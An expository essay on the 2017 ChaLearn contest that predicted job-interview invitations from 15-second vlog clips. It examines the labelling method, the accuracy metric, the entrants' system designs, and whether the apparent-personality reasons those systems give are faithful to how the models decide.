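# Apparent personality and transcripts as reasons for a model's decision

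## Predicting a job interview invitation from a short video

Apparent personality is the set of traits that observers attribute to a person from a brief impression, whether or not the person has them. Psychologists commonly describe personality along five dimensions, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Computer scientists have built models that predict, from a few seconds of video, how observers would rate the speaker on these dimensions. Some also predict whether observers would invite the speaker to a job interview. The evidence on whether such impressions are accurate is inconclusive, according to the survey *First Impressions* (2018).

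A recruiter who receives such a prediction will want a reason for it. A trait reason attributes the decision to a trait the person appeared to have, such as agreeableness. A transcript reason attributes it to what the person said or how she worded it, such as her fluent language. Either kind of reason can sound sensible and still have little to do with how the model made its prediction.

In 2017 ChaLearn, which has run computer vision contests since 2011, held a competition to predict job interview invitations from 15-second video clips. Teams also had to explain their predictions in writing. According to ChaLearn, this was the first academic competition to assess the explanatory abilities of models.

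### The clips

The contest used First Impressions, a collection ChaLearn had put together for an earlier contest on personality alone. Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe in *ChaLearn LAP 2016* how they downloaded 13,951 YouTube videos, favouring question-and-answer videos in which one person talks to the camera. They discarded footage that was too short or not in English, which left 8,581 videos, and used software to cut these into 32,139 candidate clips of 15 seconds. They then checked the clips by hand, removed those with shaky cameras, advertising, nudity or abrupt cuts, and kept 10,000.

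The 10,000 clips come from 3,060 videos on 2,764 channels. The most common keywords include "vlog", "makeup" and "beauty", so the "candidates" are vloggers. The organisers acknowledge that these people may never have meant the footage as a job application.

The organisers added transcripts for the 2017 contest. Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining First Impressions* that a professional service transcribed about 375,000 words, or some 37 per clip. Any reason based on a transcript therefore has to rest on a few sentences.

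The organisers set aside 6,000 clips for training, 2,000 for validation (trial runs during the contest) and 2,000 for the final test. They did not keep clips from the same video in the same set, and Escalante and colleagues found that 84% of the test clips share a source video with at least one training clip. They point out that the clips show different moments, with different poses and camera positions. Even so, a model that has learned how observers rated a person in one clip has an advantage when it rates another clip of the same person. An employer's model would not have that advantage with a new applicant.

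### From votes to scores

The labels came from about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw two clips side by side and answered six questions by choosing "Left", "Right" or "Don't know". Five of the questions covered the Big Five traits, with one pair of adjectives for each.

| What the question stood for | What the worker saw |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | Friendly (vs. reserved) |
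| Agreeableness | Authentic (vs. self-interested) |
| Conscientiousness | Organized (vs. sloppy) |
| Neuroticism, reversed | Comfortable (vs. uneasy) |
| Openness | Imaginative (vs. practical) |
| Invitation | Who would you rather invite for a job interview? |

The organisers reversed neuroticism so that a high score is favourable on every trait. In this data, "agreeable" means only that workers found a person more authentic than other vloggers. Psychologists' questionnaires use many more items to measure a trait.

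The instructions also made personality central to the invitation decision. Ponce-López and colleagues asked the workers to imagine that they were human resources specialists in a growing company that had already checked the candidates' competence. The workers were to judge personality from the clips, then decide whom to interview, and the invitation question came right after five questions about personality. It is therefore not surprising that the trait labels account for nearly all the variation in the invitation labels (a coefficient of determination of 0.91, where 1 would be all of it). Recruiters with a CV in hand and a particular job to fill might decide quite differently.

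The organisers asked workers to compare pairs of clips because some workers are harsh and others lenient. If each worker gave marks out of ten, a 6 from one could mean the same as an 8 from another. Choosing between two clips avoids this problem, since a harsh worker is harsh on both.

The price is that comparisons are not yet scores. To get from one to the other the organisers fitted a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard statistical model for contests between pairs. It gives every clip a number *w* and assumes that the probability of choosing clip A over clip B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

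$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_A - w_B)}}$$

If Maria's clip has *w* = 1 and Tom's has *w* = 0, the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that a worker will choose Maria. The probability would be 50% if the two values were equal and 88% if Maria's were higher by 2.

Only the votes are known, so a program searches for the number for each clip that would make the actual votes most probable. If four workers had compared Maria with Tom and three had chosen Maria, the best-fitting difference between their numbers would be about 1.1, which gives Maria a 75% probability of being chosen. In the real data, each pair of clips got a single vote, so most of the information is indirect, such as Maria beating Carla and Carla beating Tom. The workers judged 321,684 pairs, which puts each clip in about 64 comparisons on average. The organisers chose the pairs so that short chains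 of comparisons connect all the clips.

The result is a label between 0 and 1 for each trait and for the invitation. "Invitation score" refers to both the invitation label and a model's prediction of it. An invitation score of 0.6 places a person on a scale relative to the other vloggers in the collection. It does not mean that 60% of observers would invite that person.

### How far observers agree

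A model can predict people's impressions of strangers only if observers agree to some extent. The original votes cannot show whether they do, because no two workers saw the same pair. The organisers therefore showed 100 of the pairs to 12 people, six men and six women, and used entropy to measure how much their answers varied. Entropy is 0 when all twelve give the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread as evenly as possible.

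The twelve agreed significantly more than chance would produce on every trait. They agreed most on who was more organised (conscientiousness, with an average entropy of 0.72) and least on who was more imaginative (openness, 0.85). These figures are closer to 1 than "significantly" might suggest. With only two possible answers, an entropy of 0.72 would correspond to a split of about 80 to 20, and 0.85 to about 72 to 28. This is only a rough guide, because "Don't know" was a third answer and the figures are averages over 100 pairs.

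The fitted scores show similar limits. For checks on the labels, Escalante and colleagues report a reconstruction accuracy above 0.65. This means the scores correctly predicted which clip a worker had chosen in more than 65% of the cases not used for fitting, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

*On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) notes that the labels also belong to clips, not people. Two clips of the same speaker, taken from one video, have invitation scores of 0.67 and 0.46. In *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) went back to the original comparisons and found that the votes are biased by gender, ethnicity, age and attractiveness, and that converting them into scores may magnify this bias.

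A model that predicts these labels well has learned what raters tend to think of vloggers, though the raters disagreed with one another. Nobody collected data on job performance, so the model has not learned who would do a job well.

### The two stages of the contest

The contest ran from January 10 to April 10, 2017, according to ChaLearn (2017). In the first stage, the teams predicted the invitation score. They had the training clips with all the labels, and they could submit predictions for the validation clips and see their results immediately. The test clips came last, without labels, and each team had five attempts at predicting their scores.

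The organisers encouraged teams to use apparent personality but supplied trait labels only for the training clips. When a system's explanation for a test clip refers to a trait, it therefore relies on the system's own estimate of that trait, not on an observer's judgement of the clip. That estimate may be wrong even when the predicted invitation score is right.

In the second stage, teams had to justify each recommendation in text that a person could understand, and they could add pictures. A jury of experts graded the results. ChaLearn called the event a "coopetition" because teams also earned credit for sharing code, and a team could enter the second stage with another team's prediction system.

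Two teams completed the second stage. The system from BU-NKU, a team from Boğaziçi University and Namik Kemal University in Turkey, gave trait reasons, for instance that a woman is invited because she appears agreeable and not neurotic. The system from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands produced much longer reports that included transcript reasons. One report included the speaker's word count (47), a comparison with the other vloggers' counts, and a note that a higher count typically raises the overall score.

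In *Modeling, Recognizing, and Explaining Apparent Personality from Videos*, the journal version of the organisers' account, Escalante, Kaya and colleagues write that hiring decisions should not be based on apparent personality, and that such tools should instead give insight into interviewers' decisions and expose their biases.

### What the accuracy figure means

The winning entry scored 0.9209 on predicting the interview invitation, which does not mean it was right 92% of the time.

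Escalante and colleagues print the following formula for accuracy, where *t* is a clip's label, *p* the prediction, *t̄* the average label and *N* the number of test clips:

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |t_i - p_i| \Big/ \sum_{i=1}^{N} |t_i - \bar{t}|$$

The idea is to divide a model's total error by the error one would make by guessing the average every time. Ponce-López and colleagues, who used the same formula in 2016, explain that constant guesses of the average then score 0 and perfect predictions score 1. (Taken literally, the stray 1/*N* in front would push every entry to almost exactly 1, so it is presumably a slip.)

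The reported scores do not fit this. In the 2018 results, a row for always guessing the average shows 0.8817 where the formula should give 0. The number does make sense under a simpler definition, 1 minus the mean absolute error:

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |t_i - p_i|$$

According to a footnote by Ponce-López and colleagues, the 2016 leaderboard used this version, without the division. It is fairly safe to infer from the 0.8817 that the 2017 contest did the same.

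The simpler version of accuracy can give a high score to a model that doesn't distinguish between people, because most labels lie near the middle of the scale. If three clips have invitation scores of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and a model answers 0.50 every time, its errors are 0.10, 0 and 0.10. The mean error is 0.067, so the accuracy is 0.933.

Always guessing the average scores 0.8817 on the real test clips, so that is the baseline for judging other scores on this data. The organisers found the result "somewhat concerning". They attributed it to the similar distribution of labels in the training and test clips, and pointed out that the average is a poor guess for people at either end of the scale, for whom an invitation decision is clearest. Escalante and colleagues left this baseline out of the journal version, so its readers cannot see how easy it is to get a high score. *Multi-modal expressive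 personality recognition in data non-ideal audiovisual* (2025) still uses the same measure, defining accuracy on this data as the average of 1 minus the absolute error.

### The ranking

Seventy-two participants registered, and there were four valid entries. The table compares these entries with the organisers' baseline, a neural network that combined pictures, sound and transcripts, and with guessing the average. The last column is calculated from the reported scores.

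| Rank | Entry | What it used | Accuracy | Error compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BU-NKU | Face, background scene, sound | 0.9209 | 33% smaller |
| – | Organisers' baseline | Pictures, sound, transcripts | 0.9162 | 29% smaller |
| 2 | PML | Face | 0.9157 | 29% smaller |
| 3 | ROCHCI | Face, sound, selected words | 0.9018 | 17% smaller |
| – | Always guess the average | Nothing | 0.8817 | – |
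| 4 | FDMB | Face, changes between frames | 0.8721 | 8% larger |

Only the winner beat the baseline, and the fourth entry did worse than using no model. The gap between the baseline and PML on ChaLearn's *First Impressions V2 (CVPR'17)* results page is less than 0.0005, too small to support any conclusion. The Delft system, which its makers kept simple so they could explain it, reached 0.8877, only slightly better than guessing the average.

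The organisers also tested their baseline on one source of information at a time. Pictures alone scored 0.9076, sound alone scored 0.9032, and the better of two models that used only transcripts scored 0.8865. Adding transcripts to pictures and sound raised the score from 0.9159 to 0.9162.

The task is easier to understand as a yes-or-no choice. Escalante and colleagues counted every invitation score above the training average as "invite" and the rest as "do not invite", and adapted the BU-NKU system to choose between the two. It was right for 77.1% of the test clips, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The system can therefore anticipate observers' judgments, but it still gets more than a fifth of the clips wrong. A system like this will give equally fluent reasons for its correct and incorrect predictions.

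### Faithful and plausible reasons

The organisers, Escalante and colleagues, use "explainability" for mechanisms that can give the rationale behind a decision, and "interpretability" for revealing which parts of a model's structure influence the decision. Neither term distinguishes a true rationale from one that is merely persuasive, so making that distinction requires further terms.

An explanation is faithful if it states what the prediction actually depended on. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A post-hoc rationalisation is a plausible reason given after a decision that does not state the decision's real basis. A surrogate model is a simple model that people can read, fitted afterwards to imitate or stand in for a complex one.

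Suppose Ines always eats at the nearest restaurant, and a friend asks why she chose tonight's. "It was the nearest" is a faithful answer. "The reviews are excellent" sounds more plausible, but it is a post-hoc rationalisation if Ines only looked up the reviews after she sat down. The friend then looks at her last twenty dinners and finds that the rule "Ines picks the cheapest place" fits eighteen of them. This rule is a surrogate model. It is easy to understand and nearly always predicts where she eats, but it is wrong about why she eats there. It works because the restaurants near her flat happen to be cheap, and it will fail if an expensive one opens next door.

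A casual check would not expose either faulty answer, since the reviews may really be excellent and the cheap restaurant really is cheap. An explanation isn't faulty just because it comes afterwards, since "it was the nearest" came afterwards too.

Ponce-López and colleagues found that the labels for the five traits in the First Impressions data rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.80 for every pair. The traits were even more strongly correlated in the teams' predictions for the 2016 contest. A rule based on agreeableness can therefore match many decisions that depended on extraversion, or on something in the face that correlates with both.

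## What it means to give an apparent trait as a reason

One of the BU-NKU system's explanations was, in short, that a woman is invited because she seems agreeable. A recruiter could take this as a claim about the woman, about the observers whose labels trained the model, or about the model's computation, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| What the recruiter may take the reason to mean | Evidence needed |
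|---|---|
| The person: she is agreeable, which is a reason to invite her | Measures that don't rely on the clip, such as questionnaires, ratings by people who know her, or her behaviour over time |
| The observers: people who find a speaker agreeable want to invite that speaker for that reason | Observers' ratings, and an experiment in which a change in perceived agreeableness changes their invitations |
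| The model: its estimate of her agreeableness raised her invitation score | The model's internal steps, or a test that changes the estimate and recomputes the score |

### The person, the observers and the model

Strictly speaking, saying that someone "seems" agreeable does not claim that they are agreeable. Recruiters will probably read it that way anyway, since an employer gains little from inviting someone who only looks agreeable for 15 seconds.

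*First Impressions* treats behaviour as a function of the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), and apparent personality as a function of the person, the situation and the observer, A = f(P, S, O). Anyone inferring the person from the impression therefore has to allow for the situation and the observer. The situation can matter a good deal. *Assessment of Personality Dimensions Across Situations Using Conversational Speech* (2025) compared a neutral interview with a stressful client interaction and found that participants' perceived personalities differed significantly between the two. In the ChaLearn data, one vlogger has a conscientiousness label of 0.58 in one video and 0.78 in another.

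Impressions of extraversion may be more trustworthy. Caldwell and Burger (1998) think it is probably the easiest of the Big Five to assess in a job interview, because an interview is a social interaction and extraverts talk more and are more expressive. *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on Algorithmic Job Candidate Screening* (Liem et al., 2018) cites research in which strangers were remarkably accurate at judging extraversion from brief samples of behaviour. It also describes psychologist David Funder's model, in which accuracy depends partly on how much information the judge has, so an hour's assessment is more accurate than a speed date. A 15-second clip is closer to the speed date, and these findings give little reason to trust impressions of agreeableness.

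Comparing trait scores with something outside the video would give better evidence. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* reports that automated conscientiousness scores from video interviews correlated positively with high school grades and with scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. The ChaLearn data contain no outcomes of this kind.

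The claim about the observers fits the organisers' aim of exposing interviewers' biases. It can be useful even when the observers are wrong about the person. For example, an employer can learn that interviewers reject people for looking uneasy, whether or not those people are uneasy.

A trait reason is faithful, in the sense defined earlier, only if the claim about the model is true. The other two claims could both be true even if the model never estimates agreeableness.

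Three invented applicants show how the claims come apart. In each case the system produces the same sentence, "invited because this person seems agreeable".

- Nadia is kind, as her colleagues confirm, but she looks stern on video and observers find her cold. The model gives her a high score because of her brightly lit room. The sentence is right about Nadia and wrong about the observers and the model.
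- Oskar is selfish but charming. Observers find him authentic and want to invite him for that reason, while the model bases its score on his bookshelf. Only the claim about the observers is true.
- Pia is not agreeable and observers don't find her so. The model overestimates her agreeableness and raises her invitation score accordingly. Only the claim about the model is true.

Pia's explanation is the faithful one, although the model was mistaken about her.

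### The regression from traits to invitations

The main statistical support for trait reasons in this data comes from Güçlütürk and colleagues, who describe the organisers' baseline in *Multimodal First Impression Analysis with Deep Residual Networks*. They also fitted a linear regression that predicts the invitation label from the five trait labels:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_O O + b_C C + b_E E + b_A A + b_N N$$

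The letters O to N are a clip's labels for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and reversed neuroticism. Each *b* is a weight, and the standard method chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors. To get stable weights, Güçlütürk and colleagues used bootstrapping, refitting the regression on many random resamples of the data and averaging the results.

Escalante and colleagues report a coefficient of determination (R²) of 0.9058 for the regression, the figure rounded to 0.91 earlier. Conscientiousness had the largest weight, above 0.33, and extraversion the smallest, below 0.09. A permutation test, which repeats the analysis with shuffled labels to see what chance alone can produce, gave a p-value far below 0.001.

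To explain an individual decision, Güçlütürk and colleagues named the two traits that contributed most to it. A standard way to compute a trait's contribution is to multiply its weight by the person's deviation from the average on that trait. The table applies this method to an invented vlogger, Lena. All the numbers are made up, though the weights for conscientiousness and extraversion stay within the reported limits. The average is 0.50 for every trait and for the invitation.

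| Trait | Weight | Lena's score | Deviation from average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.015 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.034 |
| Extraversion | 0.08 | 0.80 | +0.30 | +0.024 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.050 |
| Neuroticism, reversed | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.010 |

The contributions add up to 0.113, so the regression predicts an invitation score of 0.613. The explanation would be that Lena seems agreeable and conscientious. Agreeableness comes first even though conscientiousness has the larger weight, because Lena is further above average on agreeableness. The explanation leaves out extraversion, her most striking trait, and her slight uneasiness, which counted against her.

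The predictors and the outcome in this regression are all workers' labels, so it bears on the claim about the observers but is not evidence that Lena is agreeable. It also does not show that a neural network that predicts her invitation score from video uses her agreeableness to do so.

The regression is limited even as evidence about the observers. *Head Matters* (2021) describes the weights as a way to assess the "influence" of the traits on interview scores, and Escalante and colleagues use the same word. "Influence" implies that a worker's opinion of a trait changed the worker's decision. An R² of 0.91 shows that the answers are correlated, which could happen for other reasons.

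### General liking as a rival explanation

The halo effect is the tendency for an overall evaluation of someone to influence judgements about their specific traits. *First Impressions* gives the example that attractive people also seem more intelligent.

The labels are open to this effect because each worker answered all six questions about a pair of clips on the same form. Suppose a worker simply likes Maria better than Tom. He picks her as friendlier, more authentic and more organised, and he also picks her for the interview. His trait answers then predict the invitation perfectly, although none of the traits influenced it.

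Liem and colleagues think the form may encourage such answers. Every question puts the favourable adjective first, and workers have to choose between two people, so they may consistently prefer the one "they like best". After looking at clips with very high and very low scores, Liem and colleagues wonder whether the labels are really ratings of youthful attractiveness. They recommend treating the invitation labels as preference ratings. They doubt that reversing the wording of some questions, a common remedy, would help, because paid workers in a hurry might not read carefully enough.

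A rough calculation shows how far liking alone could go. Assume that the invitation label measures nothing but general liking, and that each trait label is general liking plus some unrelated variation, equally large for all five traits. If any two trait labels have a correlation of *r*, the five together predict the invitation label with

$$R^2 = \frac{5r}{1 + 4r}$$

For the real trait labels, *r* lies between 0.55 and 0.80, which gives an R² between 0.86 and 0.95. The midpoint, 0.675, gives 0.91. The close match is partly luck, since the midpoint may not be the typical correlation and the real invitation labels contain noise of their own. Still, an R² of about 0.91 is roughly what one would expect if traits played no part in the workers' decisions.

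Liking is unlikely to explain all of the workers' answers. Escalante and colleagues report that being a woman has a correlation of 0.21 with the extraversion label and 0.17 with openness, but only 0.07 with the invitation and −0.02 with agreeableness. If every answer reflected general liking plus unrelated variation, a characteristic that raised one label would tend to raise them all. The workers evidently distinguished between traits to some extent, and some presumably also followed the instruction to judge personality first.

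There are at least four accounts of what happened when a worker filled in the form.

| Account | What one should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The worker judged the traits and based the invitation on them | Changing the impression of one trait, while liking stays the same, changes the invitation |
| The worker liked one person better and answered every question accordingly | The trait weights shrink towards zero when the regression also includes a direct rating of liking |
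| The worker chose whom to invite and picked adjectives to match | The trait answers change when the form has no invitation question |
| Something visible, such as a smile, affected the trait answers and the invitation separately | Traits no longer predict invitations among clips that are alike in that respect |

Several factors could fit the last account. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* discusses facial expression, attractiveness, age, gender and ethnicity as influences on first impressions. It cites research that found emotional expression to be the most important reason impressions of the same face vary. More than one account could be true of the same worker.

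The fitted scores cannot be used to distinguish these accounts, because all four would produce correlated trait and invitation labels. The original votes, which Jacques Junior and colleagues analysed, contain more information. One could count how often workers chose the same clip on every question, and check whom they invited when their trait answers were split. If nearly all the forms favoured one clip throughout, it would be unlikely that workers weighed five separate traits. But the votes cannot show which judgement a worker made first.

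Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they show two groups of workers the same clip of Lena and tell only one group that she always finishes projects on time. They would then ask the workers how organised she seems, how much they like her, and whether they would invite her. If the extra information raises her conscientiousness rating and her invitations but leaves liking unchanged, that would be good evidence that perceived conscientiousness affects invitations. If liking rises too, the result is ambiguous.

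It would also help to ask one group of workers only about traits and another only about invitations, so that the answers could not agree just because one person filled in the whole form. A liking that most observers share, for instance for attractive people, could still affect both sets of answers.

### Why the individual weights are hard to interpret

Even if perceived traits do affect invitations, it doesn't follow that conscientiousness matters nearly four times as much as extraversion, as the weights suggest.

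A weight of 0.34 for conscientiousness means that if two clips differ by 0.10 on conscientiousness and have the same labels on the other four traits, their predicted invitation scores differ by 0.034. Such pairs are unusual in this data because a person who looks more organised usually looks more comfortable and authentic too.

When traits are correlated, a regression can also credit one trait with another's effect. If the labels for agreeableness and conscientiousness were the same for every clip, weights of 0.25 and 0.34 would give exactly the same predictions as 0.59 and 0, or 0 and 0.59. The data could not distinguish between these pairs of weights, but each pair would produce different explanations. The real correlations are less extreme, at up to 0.80, and with thousands of clips the weights are probably fairly precise, but the regression could still credit a trait for the wrong reason.

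One possible wrong reason is that some trait labels are noisier than others. If only general liking matters, as assumed earlier, the regression will give the most weight to the label that tracks liking most closely. A label with a quarter of the noise variance of another gets four times the weight. Conscientiousness could owe part of its large weight to this, since the organisers' twelve observers agreed on it more than on any other trait. Nobody can tell from the regression alone how large that part is.

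Other methods can also rank the traits differently. BU-NKU's decision tree, which works on predicted traits, ranks agreeableness first, neuroticism second and conscientiousness third. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the regression uses observers' labels and predicts a score, while the tree predicts a yes or no. But a recruiter who asks which trait matters most will get an answer that depends on the method the system's makers chose.

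Liem and colleagues had the same problem with the facial, vocal and textual measurements in their own system. One technique they tried was principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measurements with uncorrelated mixtures of them. For traits, this would solve the statistical problem but weaken the explanation, because the largest mixture would combine all five traits and might best be described as making a good impression.

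### The case for trait reasons

Trait reasons have advantages over most alternatives. There are only five traits, while one of the face descriptors in the BU-NKU system has 50,112 numbers per clip. Nobody could use those numbers as a reason, even if they described the model's input faithfully. A recruiter can quickly understand "agreeable but uneasy" and compare it with another interviewer's impression.

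A system that gives traits as reasons also uses terms in which many recruiters already think. ChaLearn suggested using predicted traits to explain decisions, and pointed out that hiring managers who use standardised personality profiles already know the Big Five. Caldwell and Burger cite research suggesting that recruiters frequently infer personality-like traits from applicants' background information. The system may therefore state judgements that recruiters would otherwise make silently.

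Familiarity also has a drawback, because a recruiter who knows agreeableness from a full questionnaire may well equate the trait with a single question, which Liem and colleagues warn against. They cite studies in which other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. These studies support taking observers seriously, but they do not show that strangers' votes on 15-second clips would predict it as well.

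The best argument for giving traits as reasons is that people can dispute them. If a system rejects Lena because she seems uneasy, she can reply that she was ill that day, and a second recruiter can watch the clip and disagree. The dispute is more productive when both sides can point to something in the clip. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) provides such evidence in its MM-OCEAN dataset, which pairs 1,104 First Impressions videos with about 13,500 human-verified observations of expression, action, sound and background. The paper uses them to test whether AI models can connect their personality ratings to observable cues.

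Whether Lena can successfully dispute the reason depends on which claim the recruiter meant. References from former colleagues could refute the claim that she is an anxious person, but not the claim that observers find her uneasy on video. She also couldn't learn from the references or the second recruiter whether the model's estimate of her uneasiness lowered her score.

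## Whether the decision passes through the traits

To find out whether her apparent uneasiness lowered her score, Lena would have to know how the system connects its trait estimates to its invitation score. Three systems from the 2017 contest each produce six scores, one for each of five traits and one for the invitation, but they differ in whether they use the trait scores to compute the invitation score.

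### Three designs

Bekhouche, Dornaika and colleagues (2017), in *Personality Traits and Job Candidate Screening via Analyzing Facial Videos*, describe the PML entry, which came second. Their design is sequential:

> video → texture of the face → five trait scores → invitation score

The program describes the texture of the face at several scales and averages the description over all frames. Five regression models, one per trait, turn this description into trait scores. A sixth model receives only these five scores. It uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts an applicant's invitation score mainly from the labels of training clips with similar trait scores.

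Two applicants with the same five trait scores get the same invitation score, even if they look nothing alike. A trait reason can therefore be faithful in this design, and a recruiter can check it. If Lena's uneasiness counted against her, replacing her neuroticism score with the average and rerunning the last step should raise her invitation score. This check would not reveal leakage, where a number called "neuroticism" also carries other information about her. Bekhouche and colleagues did not complete the explanation stage, so the jury never graded trait reasons from this design, the one best suited to producing them.

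The organisers' baseline network has a parallel design:

> video → shared features → five trait scores
>
> video → shared features → invitation score

One part of the network processes pictures and another processes sound. The network joins the resulting features, and its last layer computes six weighted sums of them, one for each of the five traits and one for the invitation. Deleting the trait outputs from the trained network would not change any invitation score.

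Suppose one of the shared features responds to smiling and has a positive weight for both agreeableness and the invitation. A woman who smiles will get a high score on both, and "She was invited because she seems agreeable" would sound right even though the network never used its agreeableness score to decide. The trait labels did influence which features the network learned, and some features may track agreeableness quite well, but the trait outputs alone can't show whether those features raised her invitation score. Güçlütürk and colleagues proposed explaining a decision by naming the two largest contributions in a regression on the labels, but this network does not perform that regression.

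In the winning BU-NKU system, one model gives the score and another gives the reason:

> video → features → first predictions → random forest → invitation score
>
> video → features → first predictions → random forest → five trait scores → high or low → decision tree → reason

### How the winning system gets its score

Kaya, Gürpınar and Salah (2017), in *Multi-modal Score Fusion and Decision Trees for Explainable Automatic Job Candidate Screening*, start with three kinds of measurements.

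- For the face, the program finds the face in every frame, straightens it and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. A neural network describes each frame with 4,096 numbers. Its original task was to recognise people, and the team retrained it on more than 30,000 pictures to recognise emotions. Five statistics, such as the average and the slope over time, summarise each of these numbers for the whole clip. The team added the texture descriptor with 50,112 numbers mentioned earlier.
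- For the scene, a network trained to recognise objects describes the first frame with another 4,096 numbers. That frame includes the face as well as the background.
- For the voice, the open-source program openSMILE measures pitch, energy and other properties of the sound. The system makes no use of transcripts, so it cannot give transcript reasons.

Two regression models then make the first predictions, one from the face measurements and the other from scene and voice together. Both use a method called a kernel extreme learning machine, which with the team's settings amounts to a weighted sum of the measurements. Each model predicts all five traits and the invitation.

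The last step is stacking, in which one model combines the predictions of several others. Here that model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that are each trained on a random part of the data and whose predictions are pooled. On the validation clips, the face model scored 0.9156 for predicting the invitation, the scene and voice model 0.9061, and the forest 0.9198.

### Whether the forest uses the traits

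To predict the invitation, the forest could use only the two earlier invitation predictions, in which case the invitation score would not depend on any trait estimate. If it instead used all twelve earlier predictions, ten of which are for traits, the score could depend partly on the trait estimates and partly on the earlier invitation predictions.

Kaya and colleagues' wording suggests that the forest's inputs include the trait predictions. They write, and Escalante and colleagues repeat, that the scene measurements contribute to the final decision both directly and through the trait predictions. In their conclusion, Kaya and colleagues describe the predicted traits as high-level features for predicting the invitation, and add that the explanation stage maps traits to the invitation "also" with a decision tree. The "also" makes most sense if the forest maps traits to the invitation too.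 However, their account of the method mentions only "the predictions" of the earlier models, and the notes to their published code, *jcs*, do not list the forest's inputs either. Most likely, the forest uses trait estimates alongside direct predictions of the invitation.

Nobody has reported how much the trait estimates affect the forest's predictions. A plain weighted average of the two models' predictions scored 0.9172 on the validation clips, only 0.0026 less than the forest, which suggests that any trait inputs added little accuracy. The forest could still rely on them heavily, because when two inputs carry nearly the same information, a forest can use either one and be about equally accurate.

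### From five scores to a sentence

The written reason comes from a single decision tree, which Kaya and colleagues chose because people can read it. The program goes through these steps:

1. It compares each of the forest's five trait scores with the average for that trait in the training data. A score above the average becomes "high" and any other becomes "low".
2. It follows the tree from the top, taking one branch or the other depending on whether a trait is high or low, until it arrives at "yes" or "no".
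3. It puts the traits it met on the way into a template. If the answer is yes, the high traits come after "due to" and any low ones after "although". If the answer is no, the low traits come after "due to".
4. It adds a sentence on whether the impression of each trait came mainly from the face or the voice.
5. It attaches a picture of the face and a bar chart of the scores.

Take an invented applicant, Henrik, and assume that the average is 0.50 for every trait.

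| Trait | Henrik's predicted score | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.52 | High |
| Neuroticism, reversed | 0.52 | High |
| Conscientiousness | 0.80 | High |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | Low |
| Openness | 0.45 | Low |

The tree splits first on agreeableness. The published samples suggest that anyone who scores high on both agreeableness and reversed neuroticism gets an invitation without any further split. Henrik's explanation would therefore include these two traits, on which he is barely above average, and omit his conscientiousness.

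Dividing each trait into high and low treats scores of 0.52 and 0.80 as the same. Kaya and colleagues tried more than two levels, but the tree became less accurate. Five traits with two levels each allow only 32 patterns, so many people must share an explanation. Kaya and colleagues observed that clips from the same video got exactly the same reasons and took this as a sign of consistency, but it is a weak sign when so few patterns are available.

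The sentence about face and voice is also cruder than it looks. The program credits the face whenever the face model and the final score put a trait on the same side of the average, even if the voice indicates the same side.

In the 2017 samples, three people are invited to interview for their "high apparent agreeableness and neuroticism". The team did not mention that the neuroticism scale was reversed, so a recruiter would have read that these people were invited because they seemed anxious. Escalante and colleagues changed the word to "non-neuroticism" when they reprinted the samples.

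### What the 94.2% measures

Kaya and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.2% for the decision tree. This is the share of clips on which the tree matched the observers' invitation labels, which the team split into yes and no at the average. The team fitted the tree to those labels and not to the forest's output, so the figure doesn't measure how often the tree's answer matches the system's decision.

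Neither Kaya and colleagues nor Escalante and colleagues say which clips this figure comes from, but the system had almost certainly seen those clips in training. When Escalante and colleagues adapted the system to give yes-or-no answers, it matched the observers on 77.1% of the test clips. If the tree matched them on 94.2% of new clips, it would predict the observers' choices from five high-or-low trait judgements far better than the adapted system did from all its measurements. The adapted system was also wrong on about a quarter of the high-or-low trait judgements, and a tree could hardly be right 94% of the time with so many errors in its inputs.

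This difficulty disappears on training clips. A random forest usually reproduces its training labels closely, so its trait scores for those clips are nearly the same as the observers'. The regression in the previous section showed that the invitation is easy to predict from the observers' trait labels.

To judge whether the reason fits the decision, a recruiter needs to know how often the tree and the forest give the same answer on new clips. This cannot be worked out from their separate accuracies. If each matches the observers on eight of ten new applicants, the two agree on all ten when they are wrong about the same two people, but on only six when they are wrong about different people. Both are 77.1% accurate on the same test clips, so they could agree on anywhere from 54.2% to 100% of them.

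The program already compares the forest's score with the tree's answer for every clip. When they conflict, the explanation begins with a warning that the two "are not consistent" and that the applicant "may be re-evaluated", then gives the tree's reason. This is a sensible precaution that many systems lack. Kaya and colleagues do not report how often the warning appears, although counting the warnings on the test clips would have shown how often the forest and the tree conflict.

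The absence of a warning is only mildly reassuring, because the two models could give the same answer for different reasons. The forest's positive answer for Henrik might be based on his high conscientiousness, or on something in the scene measurements, while the tree's is based on his high agreeableness and low neuroticism.

The tree is thus an unusual surrogate model. A surrogate for the forest would normally be fitted to the forest's outputs, but this tree separately predicts what observers would decide, based on the forest's trait scores. Escalante and colleagues suggest that combining a black box with "transparent decision-level modeling", as this system does, could be the ideal solution. That description would be fair if the tree made the decision. The team could have let it do so, with some unmeasured loss of accuracy, and the reason would then have been faithful to the last step by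 design.

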